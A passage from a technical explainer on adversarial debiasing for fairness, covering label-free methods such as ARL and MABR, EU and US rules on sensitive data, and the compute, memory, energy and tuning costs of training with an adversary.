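Here $f_U$ is the adversary's output, between 0 and 1. For four borrowers with outputs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. Adding 1 keeps every borrower's weight above zero.

The method, called ARL, aims to make the model as accurate as possible for the group it serves worst. It does not try to equalise approval rates or error rates, so it can't replace an ordinary adversary if the goal is demographic parity or equalised odds. Lahoti and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on three datasets. They tuned both for overall AUC, without group labels, and averaged 10 runs. (LSAC is a dataset about law school admission.)

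| Dataset | Overall AUC | Lowest AUC of any group | AUC of the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 → 0.907 | 0.867 → 0.881 | 0.875 → 0.942 |
| LSAC | 0.813 → 0.823 | 0.790 → 0.798 | 0.824 → 0.832 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 → 0.743 | 0.674 → 0.658 | 0.774 → 0.785 |

ARL clearly helped on Adult and helped a little on LSAC, but on COMPAS the worst-served group did slightly worse. On Adult and LSAC, ARL also beat a method that used true group labels to give small groups more weight.

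ARL assumes that the other inputs and the task label carry information about the protected groups. To check this, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race and sex from them. Its accuracy for race was 90% on Adult, 94% on LSAC and 61% on COMPAS. They think the low accuracy on COMPAS helps explain ARL's poor result on that dataset. But about 85% of the people in Adult are White, so always guessing "White" would be almost as accurate as the model. The 84% accuracy for sex on Adult is better evidence for the assumption, since always guessing "male" would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

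The method is also vulnerable to wrong task labels, because the adversary can't distinguish a mislabelled person from one who is hard to classify. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that wrong labels also hurt its performance on COMPAS.

### Training against suspected shortcuts

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) keeps the gradient reversal of ordinary adversarial training but replaces the protected label with one it generates itself. At each layer of a language model, a small classifier called a bias detector uses that layer's values, but not the task label, to predict whether the main network will classify a text correctly. If the detector predicts success with high confidence, the method flags the text as one on which the main network takes a shortcut. The method also flags every text that the main network gets wrong. An adversary at each layer then learns to distinguish flagged texts from the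 others, and the encoder learns to prevent this.

The tests covered the happy-or-sad task again and 400,000 biographies, in which the task label is the person's occupation and the protected attribute is gender. BERT and RoBERTa are language models pretrained on general text. The gap is the difference in true positive rates, combined across classes as a root mean square.

| Task and model | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
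|---|---|---|
| Tweets, BERT | 77.1% → 76.6% | 24.3 → 13.7 points |
| Tweets, RoBERTa | 77.9% → 76.3% | 26.1 → 12.6 points |
| Occupations, BERT | 86.9% → 85.7% | 13.5 → 10.1 points |
| Occupations, RoBERTa | 86.3% → 85.2% | 13.2 → 10.9 points |

MABR roughly halved the gap for tweets but reduced it less for occupations. With BERT, it left smaller gaps on both tasks than two methods that use protected labels to erase linear traces of the attribute. But Yin and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary adversary that has the true labels, so we can't tell how much those labels would have helped.

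The method depends on the shortcuts being related to race or gender, but a tweet can also be easy to classify for a good reason, such as containing the word "love". In support of the idea, Yin and colleagues report that BERT's detectors were more than 79% accurate on the tweets before adversarial training, though a detector that always predicted success would be about 77% accurate, because that is how often the main network is right.

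To choose a model without protected labels, Yin and colleagues trained for as long as accuracy stayed above 98% of its highest value. This rule limits the loss of accuracy but can't show whether the gap between groups has shrunk. They also mention a criterion that balances accuracy against fairness, but measuring fairness between groups requires protected labels.

### Checking fairness without labels

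Researchers tested all the methods above on datasets with known protected labels. A developer without these labels can train with ARL or MABR but can't measure the result in the same way. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) calls sensitive information "a necessity" for guaranteeing group fairness.

A separate dataset can limit how large the gap could be. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) finds every joint distribution consistent with several incomplete datasets. Suppose the lender in the earlier example knows only that half of the applicants in each area are approved, and learns from a census that group A makes up 80% of Area 1 and 20% of Area 2. Group A's overall approval rate could then be anything from 30% to 70%, so the gap could be up to 40 points in either direction. With shares of 95% and 5%, the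 limit would be 10 points. The method makes no assumption about errors in inferred labels, but the range it gives is useful only if the information the datasets share, here the area, nearly identifies the group.

A trusted third party could also hold the labels. Lahoti and colleagues cite work on encrypting them or adding noise to protect individuals. *Beyond Internal Data* notes that such access is still hard to get. Someone still has to collect the labels, so these approaches reduce the problem without removing it. Given the margins of error above, a developer who can collect only a few thousand labels is probably better off using most of them for testing.

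### What the law allows

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not on the list, although they are still personal data. *EU digital laws* summarises the rule as a general prohibition on processing special categories unless an exception applies.

The EU's AI Act added a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, originally only for providers of high-risk AI systems. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, links it to those providers' duty to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) extended the legal basis to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The change has been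 in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

The new Article 4a permits this processing only where it is "strictly necessary". ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, an online copy of the article, lists these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
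- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

Under these conditions, an organisation may struggle to justify holding all its labels if a tenth of them work as well. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out sharing race labels with another organisation on this legal basis. Once the labels are deleted, later retraining may require new ones.

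The GDPR may also change. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that in October 2026 EU member states agreed their position on a separate proposed data law that includes changes to the GDPR.

US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to Lahoti and colleagues' 2020 summary of the federal rule, 12 CFR 1002.5. The exceptions mostly concern information needed to test compliance with fair-lending rules, so a lender may have labels for testing a model but none for training it. Wang and colleagues overlook these exceptions when they describe demographic information as completely unavailable under the rules.

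## What training a second network costs in time, memory and energy

Published figures for the extra computation that adversarial training needs differ widely. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, call the method "extremely time-consuming" and report that it nearly doubled the training time of a graph network. In timings by Liu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing*, it added at most 5% on large graphs. How often the training scheme has to run the main network can matter far more than the size of the adversary.

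### Counting passes through the main network

Let $F$ be the computation needed for one forward pass of a batch through the main network. A backward pass takes about $2F$, because each layer has to compute two gradients, one for its weights and one for its inputs. The layer below uses the input gradient to compute its own gradients. Each gradient takes about as many multiplications as the layer's forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about $3F$ in total.

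Gradient reversal adds almost no computation beyond the adversary's own. The software sums the task gradient and the reversed adversary gradient where the two branches join, then carries the result through the encoder in a single backward pass.

The projection rule can't use this shortcut because the part of $g_P$ that it removes depends on both complete gradients. The software has to compute them separately, with two backward passes through the main network. The step therefore takes $F + 2F + 2F = 5F$, which is 67% more computation than ordinary training. The projection itself adds little, since it takes a few multiplications per weight, whereas a forward pass takes at least one per weight for every person in the batch.

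Extra adversary updates also add computation. The main network stays fixed during these updates, so they need no backward pass through it. But each fresh batch must still pass through the main network once to produce the scores or hidden values that the adversary takes as input, so five extra updates add about $5F$.

Training the adversary on a separate labelled sample, as Beutel and colleagues did, requires fewer labels but more computation, because the encoder has to process the labelled batch as well as the main one, forwards and backwards. If the two batches are equally large, as theirs were, the computation doubles. A labelled batch a quarter the size of the main one would add only 25%.

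The table leaves out the adversary's own computation.

| Training scheme | Cost per main-network update | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $3F$ | – |
| Gradient reversal | $3F$ | almost none |
| Alternating updates, each on a fresh batch | $4F$ | 33% |
| Projection rule | $5F$ | 67% |
| Gradient reversal with a separate labelled batch | $6F$ | 100% |
| Gradient reversal with five extra adversary updates | $8F$ | 167% |
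| Projection rule with five extra adversary updates | $10F$ | 233% |

If the adversary takes a hidden layer as input, the extra forward passes can stop at that layer, so the figures for extra updates are upper limits.

In the strict alternation that Edwards and Storkey used, half the batches update the adversary, which takes $F$ of computation per batch, and half update the main network, which takes $3F$. The average is $2F$ per batch, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes a third less computation than in ordinary training. But the main network gets only half as many updates per epoch and may need more epochs to learn the task.

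Developers can avoid most of the computation that extra adversary updates require by reusing the same batch. Once the main network has produced its outputs for the people in that batch, the adversary can train on those outputs five times without another forward pass through the main network. But the adversary may learn patterns that exist only in that batch and not in the wider population, and the main network would then react to them.

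### Why a ten-parameter adversary can be expensive

Fairlearn's first example for the Adult data, described earlier, shows how little the adversary's size can matter. With 100 input columns, its 50-unit main network has 5,101 parameters and its three-unit adversary has 10. We can count the multiplications needed for each person in one training step:

| Training scheme | Multiplications per person | Relative to ordinary training |
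|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10,150 | 1.00 |
| Gradient reversal | 10,168 | 1.00 |
| Projection rule | 15,268 | 1.50 |
| Projection rule with five extra adversary updates | 40,593 | 4.00 |

The adversary accounts for only 18 multiplications in each training step. Nearly all the additional work comes from running the 5,101-parameter main network again, so shrinking the adversary would save almost nothing. An adversary a hundred times larger would still add less work than one extra forward pass through the main network.

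The projection rule adds 50% here instead of 67% because this network has only one hidden layer. Training doesn't change the data, so it needs no gradient for the first layer's inputs. That layer holds almost all the weights here, so the backward pass takes about $F$. The estimate of $2F$ fits deeper networks better.

A small adversary can also take more time than expected from the amount of arithmetic it does. A graphics processor (GPU) needs a minimum time to start each operation, however small. In a network this small, starting the operations can take longer than doing the multiplications. An adversary with two layers needs roughly as many operations as a main network with two layers, so it can slow training noticeably even with gradient reversal.

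### Memory and the cost of predictions

During training, memory holds the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's records and the hidden values from the forward pass, which the backward pass needs. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight, so memory holds four numbers for every weight, including the weight itself and its gradient.

An adversary needs the same four numbers for each of its own weights, which is rarely a problem. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million weights and represents each text by 768 values. At four bytes per number, training it takes about 1.8 GB of memory, not counting hidden values. An adversary with 300 hidden units that takes those 768 values as input would add less than 4 MB.

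The projection rule needs more memory, because the software has to store the first gradient while it computes the second. This adds a fifth number for every weight of the main network, or another 0.44 GB for BERT. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would add 28 GB, more than the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

Hidden values often take up more memory than the weights. On a single batch, neither gradient reversal nor the projection rule needs a second set of hidden values, but the projection rule has to keep the existing set until both backward passes have finished. With a separate labelled batch, developers can avoid doubling this memory by processing the batches one after the other and adding up their gradients. They can also discard the main network's hidden values during extra adversary updates, so those updates take more time but don't raise peak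 memory use.

Liu and colleagues trained FairGNN, Dai and Wang's adversarial method, on an RTX 4090 with two social-network graphs of about 67,000 people each. FairGNN ran on both graphs, while EDITS, a method that edits the graph before training, ran out of memory on both.

The adversary adds no time, memory or energy to predictions because the developer discards it after training. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, measured prediction times on two kinds of graphics card and found them roughly identical for all their models, with and without adversarial training.

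For a model in heavy use, the extra training may be a small part of the total computation. Suppose a lender trains on 30,000 people for 50 epochs. The projection rule adds work equal to two forward passes per person in each epoch, or 3 million forward passes in all, which is as much work as scoring 3 million applicants.

### What researchers have measured

The timings below all come from papers that propose a competing method and use adversarial training as a baseline. The researchers had no particular reason to make the adversarial code fast, so a careful implementation may take less time than reported here.

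Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, timed logistic regression with and without an adversary on the two real datasets, with equal opportunity between men and women as the goal. They used a server with TITAN Xp graphics cards, which date from 2017, so the times in seconds are out of date, though the ratios between them may have changed less. The last column gives the average time per epoch.

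| Dataset | Ordinary training | With an adversary | Whole run | Per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 22.96 s, 300 epochs | 31.76 s, 400 epochs | +38% | +4% |
| COMPAS | 6.07 s, 300 epochs | 6.93 s, 300 epochs | +14% | +14% |
| Synthetic | 5.71 s, 400 epochs | 3.97 s, 200 epochs | −30% | +39% |

On the Adult dataset, nearly all the extra time came from the 100 additional epochs. On the synthetic data, the adversary made each epoch much slower, but the adversarial run finished sooner because it had half as many epochs.

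The overhead per epoch is highest where the batches are smallest: 1,000 people for Adult, 200 for COMPAS and 100 for the synthetic data. This fits the point about start-up times, since the adversary's operations take up a larger share of a step when there is little arithmetic to do. The low figures also depend on a change to the method. To keep training stable, Roh and colleagues dropped a term that restricts its direction. This term seems to be the projection, which requires a second backward pass.

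Training time also depends on the fairness goal. For equalised odds, the same paper lists 1,200 epochs of adversarial training on the synthetic data, 450 on COMPAS and 500 on Adult. If each epoch took as long as before, adversarial training would have taken about 1.7 times as long as ordinary training on COMPAS and Adult. On the synthetic data it would have taken 4.2 times as long, compared with 30% less time than ordinary training under the earlier goal.

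Jiang and colleagues trained each model for 200 epochs with the same optimiser and repeated this five times. Adding an adversary to a standard graph network increased the running time by 88.58%, while a fairness penalty without a second network increased it by 6.41%. The penalty uses outputs the network has already computed and is added to the task loss before the backward pass, so it needs no extra passes.

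An increase of 88.58% over $3F$ gives about $5.7F$, which is between the figures for the projection rule and a complete second training step. This is far more than gradient reversal on a single batch should require, which suggests the code ran the graph network separately for the adversary.

*Balancing out Bias* contains the most extreme ratios. For the tweet and biography tasks described earlier, Han and colleagues compared ordinary training with one adversary and with several at once:

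| Task | Ordinary training | One adversary | Several adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 35 seconds | 36.1 times as long | 109.4 times as long |
| Biographies | 16 minutes | 1.3 times as long | 2.4 times as long |

Training with one adversary took about 21 minutes on both tasks. The ratio for tweets is so high mainly because ordinary training on them took only 35 seconds.

Still, 20 extra minutes is a lot for such a small network. The tweet classifier has 782,402 parameters, which matches 2,304 inputs, two hidden layers of 300 units and two outputs. Gradient reversal would need about 105 extra adversary updates on fresh batches to make each update take 36 times as much computation. The run must have included many adversary updates, many more epochs, or both. These are choices of training schedule that a second network does not require.

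Adding one adversary lengthened training but made the predictions somewhat fairer. On the tweets, the gap in true positive rates fell from 31.0 to 22.2 points, and accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.3%. On the biographies, the gap fell from 16.0 to 12.7 points, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.1%.

The newest of these timings, from December 2025, are those by Liu and colleagues on the RTX 4090. They compared FairGNN with an ordinary graph network on six graphs:

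| Graph | People | Ordinary graph network | FairGNN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 1,787 s | 1,874 s | +5% |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 1,660 s | 1,600 s | −4% |
| Credit | 30,000 | 970 s | 980 s | +1% |
| Bail | 18,876 | 559 s | 563 s | +1% |
| German | 1,000 | 13 s | 17 s | +31% |
| NBA | 403 | 4 s | 5 s | +25% |

The percentages for the two smallest graphs represent differences of four seconds and one second. On the other four, the adversary seems to add almost no time, even though FairGNN also trains an estimator for missing protected labels. Yet according to the paper's own analysis, the adversarial loss "effectively" doubles the computation needed for backpropagation, which would raise the total for a step from $3F$ to $5F$.

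The most likely explanation is that the passes through the network took up only a small part of the recorded time. For Pokec-z, a forward pass through the two-layer network needs about 2 billion multiplications. An RTX 4090 running at 1% of its rated speed could complete a whole training step in about 15 milliseconds. But 1,787 seconds over at most 200 epochs is about 9 seconds per epoch, or still 0.9 seconds if the figure covers all ten data splits in the paper. The paper counts feature extraction as part of the baselines' training time, and loading and preparing the graph may account for much of the rest. If the passes took 7% of the time, increasing their computation by 67% would lengthen the run by only 5%.

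The baselines also stopped early when further training didn't help, so FairGNN may have run for fewer epochs than the ordinary network. Adding an adversary can't make each step faster, so the result for Pokec-n must come from a difference like this or from random variation.

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) compared 18 variants of 13 fairness methods in *Through the Data Management Lens*. Post-processing methods were generally the fastest and scaled best to larger datasets, while methods that change the data or the training took longer but gave developers more control over the balance between accuracy and fairness. Adversarial training belongs to the slower group, so some of its overhead is typical of methods that intervene before the model is finished.

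### Why the figures disagree

The ratio that a paper reports depends on more than the cost of an epoch. If ordinary training runs for $n$ epochs that take $c$ seconds each, adversarial training for $n_A$ epochs that take $c_A$ seconds each, and both runs include a fixed time $T_0$ for preparation, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{T_0 + n_A\, c_A}{T_0 + n\, c}$$

Only $c_A/c$ reflects the extra passes in a step. Jiang and colleagues came closest to measuring it because they set $n_A = n$. In the timings by Roh and colleagues, the number of epochs often matters more. On Adult, the ratio of epochs, $n_A/n$, is 1.33 and $c_A/c$ is 1.04, which multiply to give the 38% increase. In the table by Liu and colleagues, a large $T_0$ probably pushes $R$ towards 1. The ratio of 36 for tweets comes from both a very small denominator and a schedule that trains the adversary heavily.

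If the main network gets the same number of updates and the adversary gets no extra ones, adding an adversary probably increases computation by anywhere from almost nothing to about 100%. "Significant overhead" is therefore too vague to check. If training takes far more than twice as long with the adversary, the cause is probably extra adversary updates or more epochs, both of which the developer can change. If it takes about the same time, the method may be efficient, or most of the measured time may have been spent on something other than the networks' computation.

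Developers can estimate the training time for their own model before a full run. They can time 100 ordinary steps and 100 adversarial steps after the data has loaded, then multiply the average time per step for each method by the number of steps they expect it to need. The number of steps is the main uncertainty, and these timings exclude the repeated runs needed for tuning.

### Energy

Energy use is average power multiplied by time, and extra passes can change both. A very small network leaves most of a graphics card idle, so extra passes may increase the time without increasing the power much. In a large model that already keeps the card busy, energy use should rise roughly in line with the number of passes.

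Direct measurements of energy use would be better, but De Martino and colleagues left adversarial debiasing out of the large energy benchmark they published in 2025, which covers 3,360 runs with six other fairness methods. Liu and colleagues describe how they measured their graphics card's power, but they report only training times when they compare efficiency.

Those times give a rough upper limit on the card's own energy use. An RTX 4090 is rated at 450 watts. At full power, the 87 extra seconds that FairGNN took on Pokec-z would use about 0.011 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in an hour. The 20 extra minutes for the tweet classifier would use about 0.15 kilowatt-hours at the same power.

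A single run of a research model this size therefore uses very little energy. Energy use matters more when the main network is a large pretrained model. If ordinary fine-tuning uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the projection rule would add about 670, and five extra adversary updates per step on fresh batches would add about another 1,670.

### Cheaper training for large pretrained models

Freezing the pretrained model and training only a small network on top of it takes the least time, memory and energy. Because the frozen part never changes, the developer can run each text through it once, store the resulting vector and reuse it in every later epoch. Han and colleagues did this in *Balancing out Bias*, using BERT for the biographies and another pretrained model for the tweets.

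BERT's layers contain about 85 million weights, and every token (a word or part of a word) goes through all of them, so a text of 100 tokens takes about 8.5 billion multiplications. A small network on top of the stored vector takes a few hundred thousand. When the vector is stored, $F$ refers only to the small network, so even 100 adversary updates per step would take far less computation than a single pass through BERT.

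The frozen model still contains all its protected information, so anyone who uses BERT's own vectors for another task gets no benefit.

An adapter is a small network inserted into the layers of a pretrained model. It compresses each vector to fewer values, expands it again and adds the result to the original vector. Training adjusts the adapters and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. Two adapters in each of BERT's 12 layers, with a compressed size of 64, have about 2.4 million weights to train, roughly 2% of the model.

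Adapters save less time than this percentage suggests. The developer can no longer store the final vectors, because they change whenever the adapters do. Each step needs a full forward pass, and the backward pass still has to travel through the frozen layers to reach the lowest adapter. But it can skip the gradients for the frozen weights, which are half of its work:

| Training scheme | Whole model | Adapters only |
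|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or gradient reversal | $3F$ | about $2F$ |
| Projection rule | $5F$ | about $3F$ |
| Projection rule with five extra adversary updates | $10F$ | about $8F$ |

With adapters, the projection rule takes about as much compute as ordinary training of the whole model. Adapters don't reduce the compute for the extra adversary updates, because those updates need only forward passes through the main model.

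The saving in memory is larger. Only the adapters need gradients and optimiser state, so the total for BERT falls from about 1.8 GB to 0.5 GB, not counting activations. The second gradient for the projection rule takes 10 MB instead of 440 MB. For a model with 7 billion weights and adapters of the same relative size, that gradient would take about 0.6 GB instead of 28 GB.

The adversary must take its input from a point above the adapters it is meant to influence, because its gradient travels only downwards from there. Small adapters may remove less protected information than full training would, so the developer should test the result with a new classifier. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly, so any gain in fairness is lost. But an organisation can store one copy of the large model with several sets of adapters, for example one trained for demographic parity and another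 for equalised odds.

A developer who needs to change all the weights can still save computation by adding the adversary late. A run with 80 ordinary epochs followed by 20 with the projection rule averages $3.4F$ of computation per step, 13% more than ordinary training. The final phase has to be long enough for the adversary to learn and the main network to adjust. If the gap between groups is still shrinking when training ends, the developer has stopped too soon.

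## Unstable training and the cost of repeated runs

The timings above are for single runs, but adversarial training often needs many. Zhang and colleagues call their method "hard to get right and often touchy" because the wrong settings quickly make it diverge. A developer may have to train the same model dozens of times to find good settings, and the repeated runs can add far more training time than the adversary adds to any one run.

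### What the failures look like

Two reference values help interpret the loss curves. If the main network ignores its inputs, the lowest task loss it can reach is $H(Y)$, the entropy of the task label. If the adversary has learned nothing, the lowest loss it can reach is $H(Z)$. In the Adult test set that Zhang and colleagues used, these values are about 0.55 and 0.64. The table assumes the goal is demographic parity; for equalised odds, the adversary's reference value is $H(Z \mid Y)$, about 0.61.

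| | Task loss | Adversary's loss | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Jumps or keeps rising | Swings widely, often far above $H(Z)$ | Erratic |
| Collapse to one prediction | Flat at $H(Y)$ | Flat at $H(Z)$ | Zero |
| Adversary too strong | As in ordinary training | Near zero | Hardly changes |
| Adversary too weak | As in ordinary training | Flat at $H(Z)$ from the start | Hardly changes |
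| Success | Somewhat above ordinary training | Dips below $H(Z)$, then returns to it | Shrinks |

Training can diverge because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. If the adversary gives a person's true group a probability of 0.001, its loss is 6.9, and at 0.000001 it is 13.8. The main network can therefore keep lowering $L_P - \alpha L_A$ by making an out-of-date adversary more wrong, even while its own task loss rises.

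The two networks can also drive each other away from a balance point. In a simple game, each network has one weight, $w$ for the main network and $u$ for the adversary. The main network updates $w to lower the product $wu$, the adversary updates $u$ to raise it, and the balance point is $w = u = 0$. If both update at once with step size $\eta$, then $w \leftarrow w - \eta u$ and $u \leftarrow u + \eta w$, and every step multiplies the distance from the balance point by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows twelvefold in 500 steps.

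The zero gaps in the earlier tests of gradient reversal on Adult and the German credit data may be due to "mode collapse", where the model makes the same prediction for every input. Fairlearn's developers also found this to be a problem on Adult. When it happens, the adversary's loss ends at the same value as in a successful run, so the failure shows up only in the task loss or the share of positive predictions.

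Weak gradients from a very strong adversary are mainly a risk when the adversary takes a hidden layer as input, because a single output score seldom identifies a person's group clearly enough to make the adversary that strong.

A weak adversary is harder to spot. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained four kinds of network to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and checked for a weak adversary by reducing $\alpha$, the strength of the gradient reversal. At $\alpha = 1$, the adversary's loss was within 0.005 of the value for guessing. At $\alpha = 0.1$, where the main network is trained less strongly against the adversary, one network's adversary reached a loss of 0.666, compared with 0.692 for guessing, which showed that it could learn. On another network, AKT, the adversary's loss still stayed at the level of guessing, so the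 check could not rule out a weak adversary there.

### Raising $\alpha$ while lowering the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues wanted equalised odds, but without adjustments their training got stuck in local minima, and the models were often closer to demographic parity. They then set $\alpha = \sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts the training steps, and made the main network's learning rate $\eta$ proportional to $1/t$.

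$\alpha$ is 1 at step 1, 10 at step 100 and 100 at step 10,000. The low early values let the main network learn something about the task before the fairness term can push it towards giving everyone the same answer. The high later values stop the task loss from outweighing the fairness term.

If the learning rate $\eta$ stayed the same, the growing $\alpha$ would make the fairness part of each step grow too. But $\eta$ falls faster than $\alpha$ rises, so with gradients of constant size, the fairness part shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the task part shrinks faster, as $1/t$. Over 10,000 steps, the task parts would add up to about 10 times the first one, and the fairness parts to about 198 times the first one. This arithmetic applies to plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, which largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall size, so a higher $\alpha$ mostly changes the direction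 of a step.

If the step sizes in the two-weight game are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the distance from the balance point never quite doubles, however long training lasts. But it doesn't shrink either, so this falling learning rate keeps the weights from growing without limit and doesn't guarantee that they converge.

### Training the adversary first

A new adversary has random weights, so its gradient contains no useful information about the protected attribute. Early updates would push the main network in an arbitrary direction. One remedy is to freeze the main network and train the adversary on its outputs before joint training begins.

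A warm-up has a similar effect. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) describes training with the gradient-reversal strength fixed at zero for the first five epochs and raised gradually afterwards. The adversary still learns during those five epochs, so both networks are partly trained by the sixth.

### Stopping on a fairness measure

The gap between groups can shrink and then grow again during training, so the last model is not always the best. Early stopping checks the model at intervals and ends training when the results are good enough. The stopping rule has to include accuracy, because a model that has collapsed to giving everyone the same prediction has no gap.

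Fairlearn's second example on Adult checks the model every 50 steps and stops training if the gap in selection rates is below 3 percentage points, accuracy is above 80% and the overall selection rate is between 1% and 99%. A person is "selected" if the model predicts a low income. The example also raises $\alpha$ as $0.3\sqrt{t}$. The table compares it with the first example, which uses the default settings.

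| | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 97.9% | 74.3% |
| Men selected | 48.5% | 87.1% |
| Gap | 49.4 points | 12.7 points |
| Accuracy for women | 90.6% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy for men | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| Overall accuracy | about 78.4% | 80.1% |

Tuning cut the gap by three quarters, and overall accuracy rose slightly, although accuracy fell for women. The gap also reversed. The first model predicted low incomes far more often for women, while the tuned model predicted them more often for men, even though low incomes are more common among the women in the data.

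The starting point was also unusually bad. Fairlearn's tuned model has a gap only 4 points smaller than that of the logistic regression Zhang and colleagues trained without an adversary, and it is 6 points less accurate.

The final gap shows that the stopping rule never took effect. One likely reason is that the code cuts the learning rate by 0.5% at every step. After about 920 of roughly 3,050 steps, the rate is a hundredth of its initial value, so the networks can barely change in the last two-thirds of training. The example also checks its progress on the test data. If the rule had stopped training, it would have done so when the gap happened to look small on that data, so the reported gap would have been too small.

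### A benchmark of 45,079 runs

In *FFB* (the Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training with seven fairness methods on ten tabular and four image datasets, with a further test on online comments. The 45,079 runs took 14,428 GPU hours, or about 19 minutes each. All methods used the same data preparation and optimiser, and each had its own list of fairness-strength settings.

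Two of the seven methods were adversarial. One, AdvDebias, attached the adversary to the main network's predictions. Its results were scattered, with no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness. For most methods, a higher strength setting gave smaller fairness gaps, but for AdvDebias the setting did not reliably control the outcome.

The other method was LAFTR, by Madras and colleagues, which attaches the adversary to a representation. Its fairness measures were the most stable of all the methods during training, so having an adversary doesn't always make training unstable. LAFTR's original loss is bounded, which may help because the main network can't gain without limit by making the adversary wrong. *FFB* doesn't test this explanation.

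The benchmark is weaker evidence about Zhang and colleagues' own training method, because it used gradient reversal for both adversarial methods and lists strengths from 0.2 to 4 for AdvDebias. Zhang and colleagues' $\sqrt{t}$ schedule reaches 4 at step 16 and keeps rising.

Dang and colleagues also found no useful middle setting when they tried strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 with gender as the protected attribute. They measured fairness by the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which show how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones at every cut-off. For three of the networks, no strength changed this area by more than the normal variation between runs. For AKT, a strength of 0.3 had little effect, but at 1 the area fell from 0.019 to 0.004 and the overall AUC dropped from 0.839 to 0.711. A finer search between 0.3 and 1 might still have found a usable setting. The adversary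 also doesn't target this measure, since hiding students' gender doesn't make predictions equally accurate for both groups.

### What tuning changes

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) object in *Different Horses for Different Courses* that the benchmark fixed the other training choices, such as learning rate and network size. They reused its code on tabular data to try seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and architecture, with three fairness strengths and several random seeds for each.

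The ranking changed with the settings. With large batches and a high learning rate on Adult, most methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, but AdvDebias and LAFTR achieved good fairness scores. When Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on the German credit data. The three methods they single out as excellent on Adult are all non-adversarial.

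This comparison favours erratic methods more than a comparison of averages would. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports an average parity gap of 16.3 points for adversarial debiasing on Adult, with a spread of 7.5 points between runs. If the runs follow a bell curve, the best of 20 would typically have a gap of about 2 points. A developer could legitimately choose that model after confirming its gap on new data, but would have had to train 20 models to find it.

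The choice of run also affects the people being classified. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose predictions changed between models of similar accuracy. On Adult, it was 17% with ordinary training and 47% with AdvDebias, the highest of any method tested. AdvDebias also had the highest share on five of the other nine datasets. Two similarly accurate loan models trained with the same method could therefore approve quite different applicants just because their random seeds or settings differed.

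### The price of a full search

A developer who tries five learning rates with each of four fairness strengths, and trains each of the 20 combinations with five random seeds, needs 100 runs. With the projection rule, each run takes 67% more computation than ordinary training, so the search takes as much computation as 167 ordinary runs.

The ordinary model needs tuning too. Trying five learning rates with five seeds each would take 25 runs, and the full search takes almost seven times as much compute as those runs. If the search used one strength instead of four, the adversary would increase the compute by only 67%. Any fairness method with an adjustable strength needs some extra runs, but it needs fewer if the strength has a predictable effect.

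At *FFB*'s average of 19 minutes per run, 100 runs would take 32 GPU hours, which most organisations can afford. The same search may be too expensive for a large model. In the earlier example of a model that takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours to fine-tune, 100 runs with the projection rule would use about 167,000 kilowatt-hours. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports using more than 10,000 A100 GPU hours for a comparison that tuned every method separately on every dataset.

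Even five seeds may be too few. With a spread of 7.5 points between runs, the average gap from five runs is uncertain by about 9 points either way, and narrowing that margin to 2 points would take more than 50 runs per setting. Results also vary between seeds without adversarial training. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six runs of a speech-recognition model that differed only in their seed. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, results varied between seeds by 2.7 times the margin of error calculated from a single run.

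The developer could instead train each of the 20 combinations once and repeat only the best four with four more seeds each. This takes 36 runs instead of 100, but one unlucky seed could eliminate a good setting. With either search, the developer needs one set of protected-attribute labels to choose the model and another to measure its gap, because the smallest of many noisy estimates is usually too low.

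### Recent attempts to make training stable

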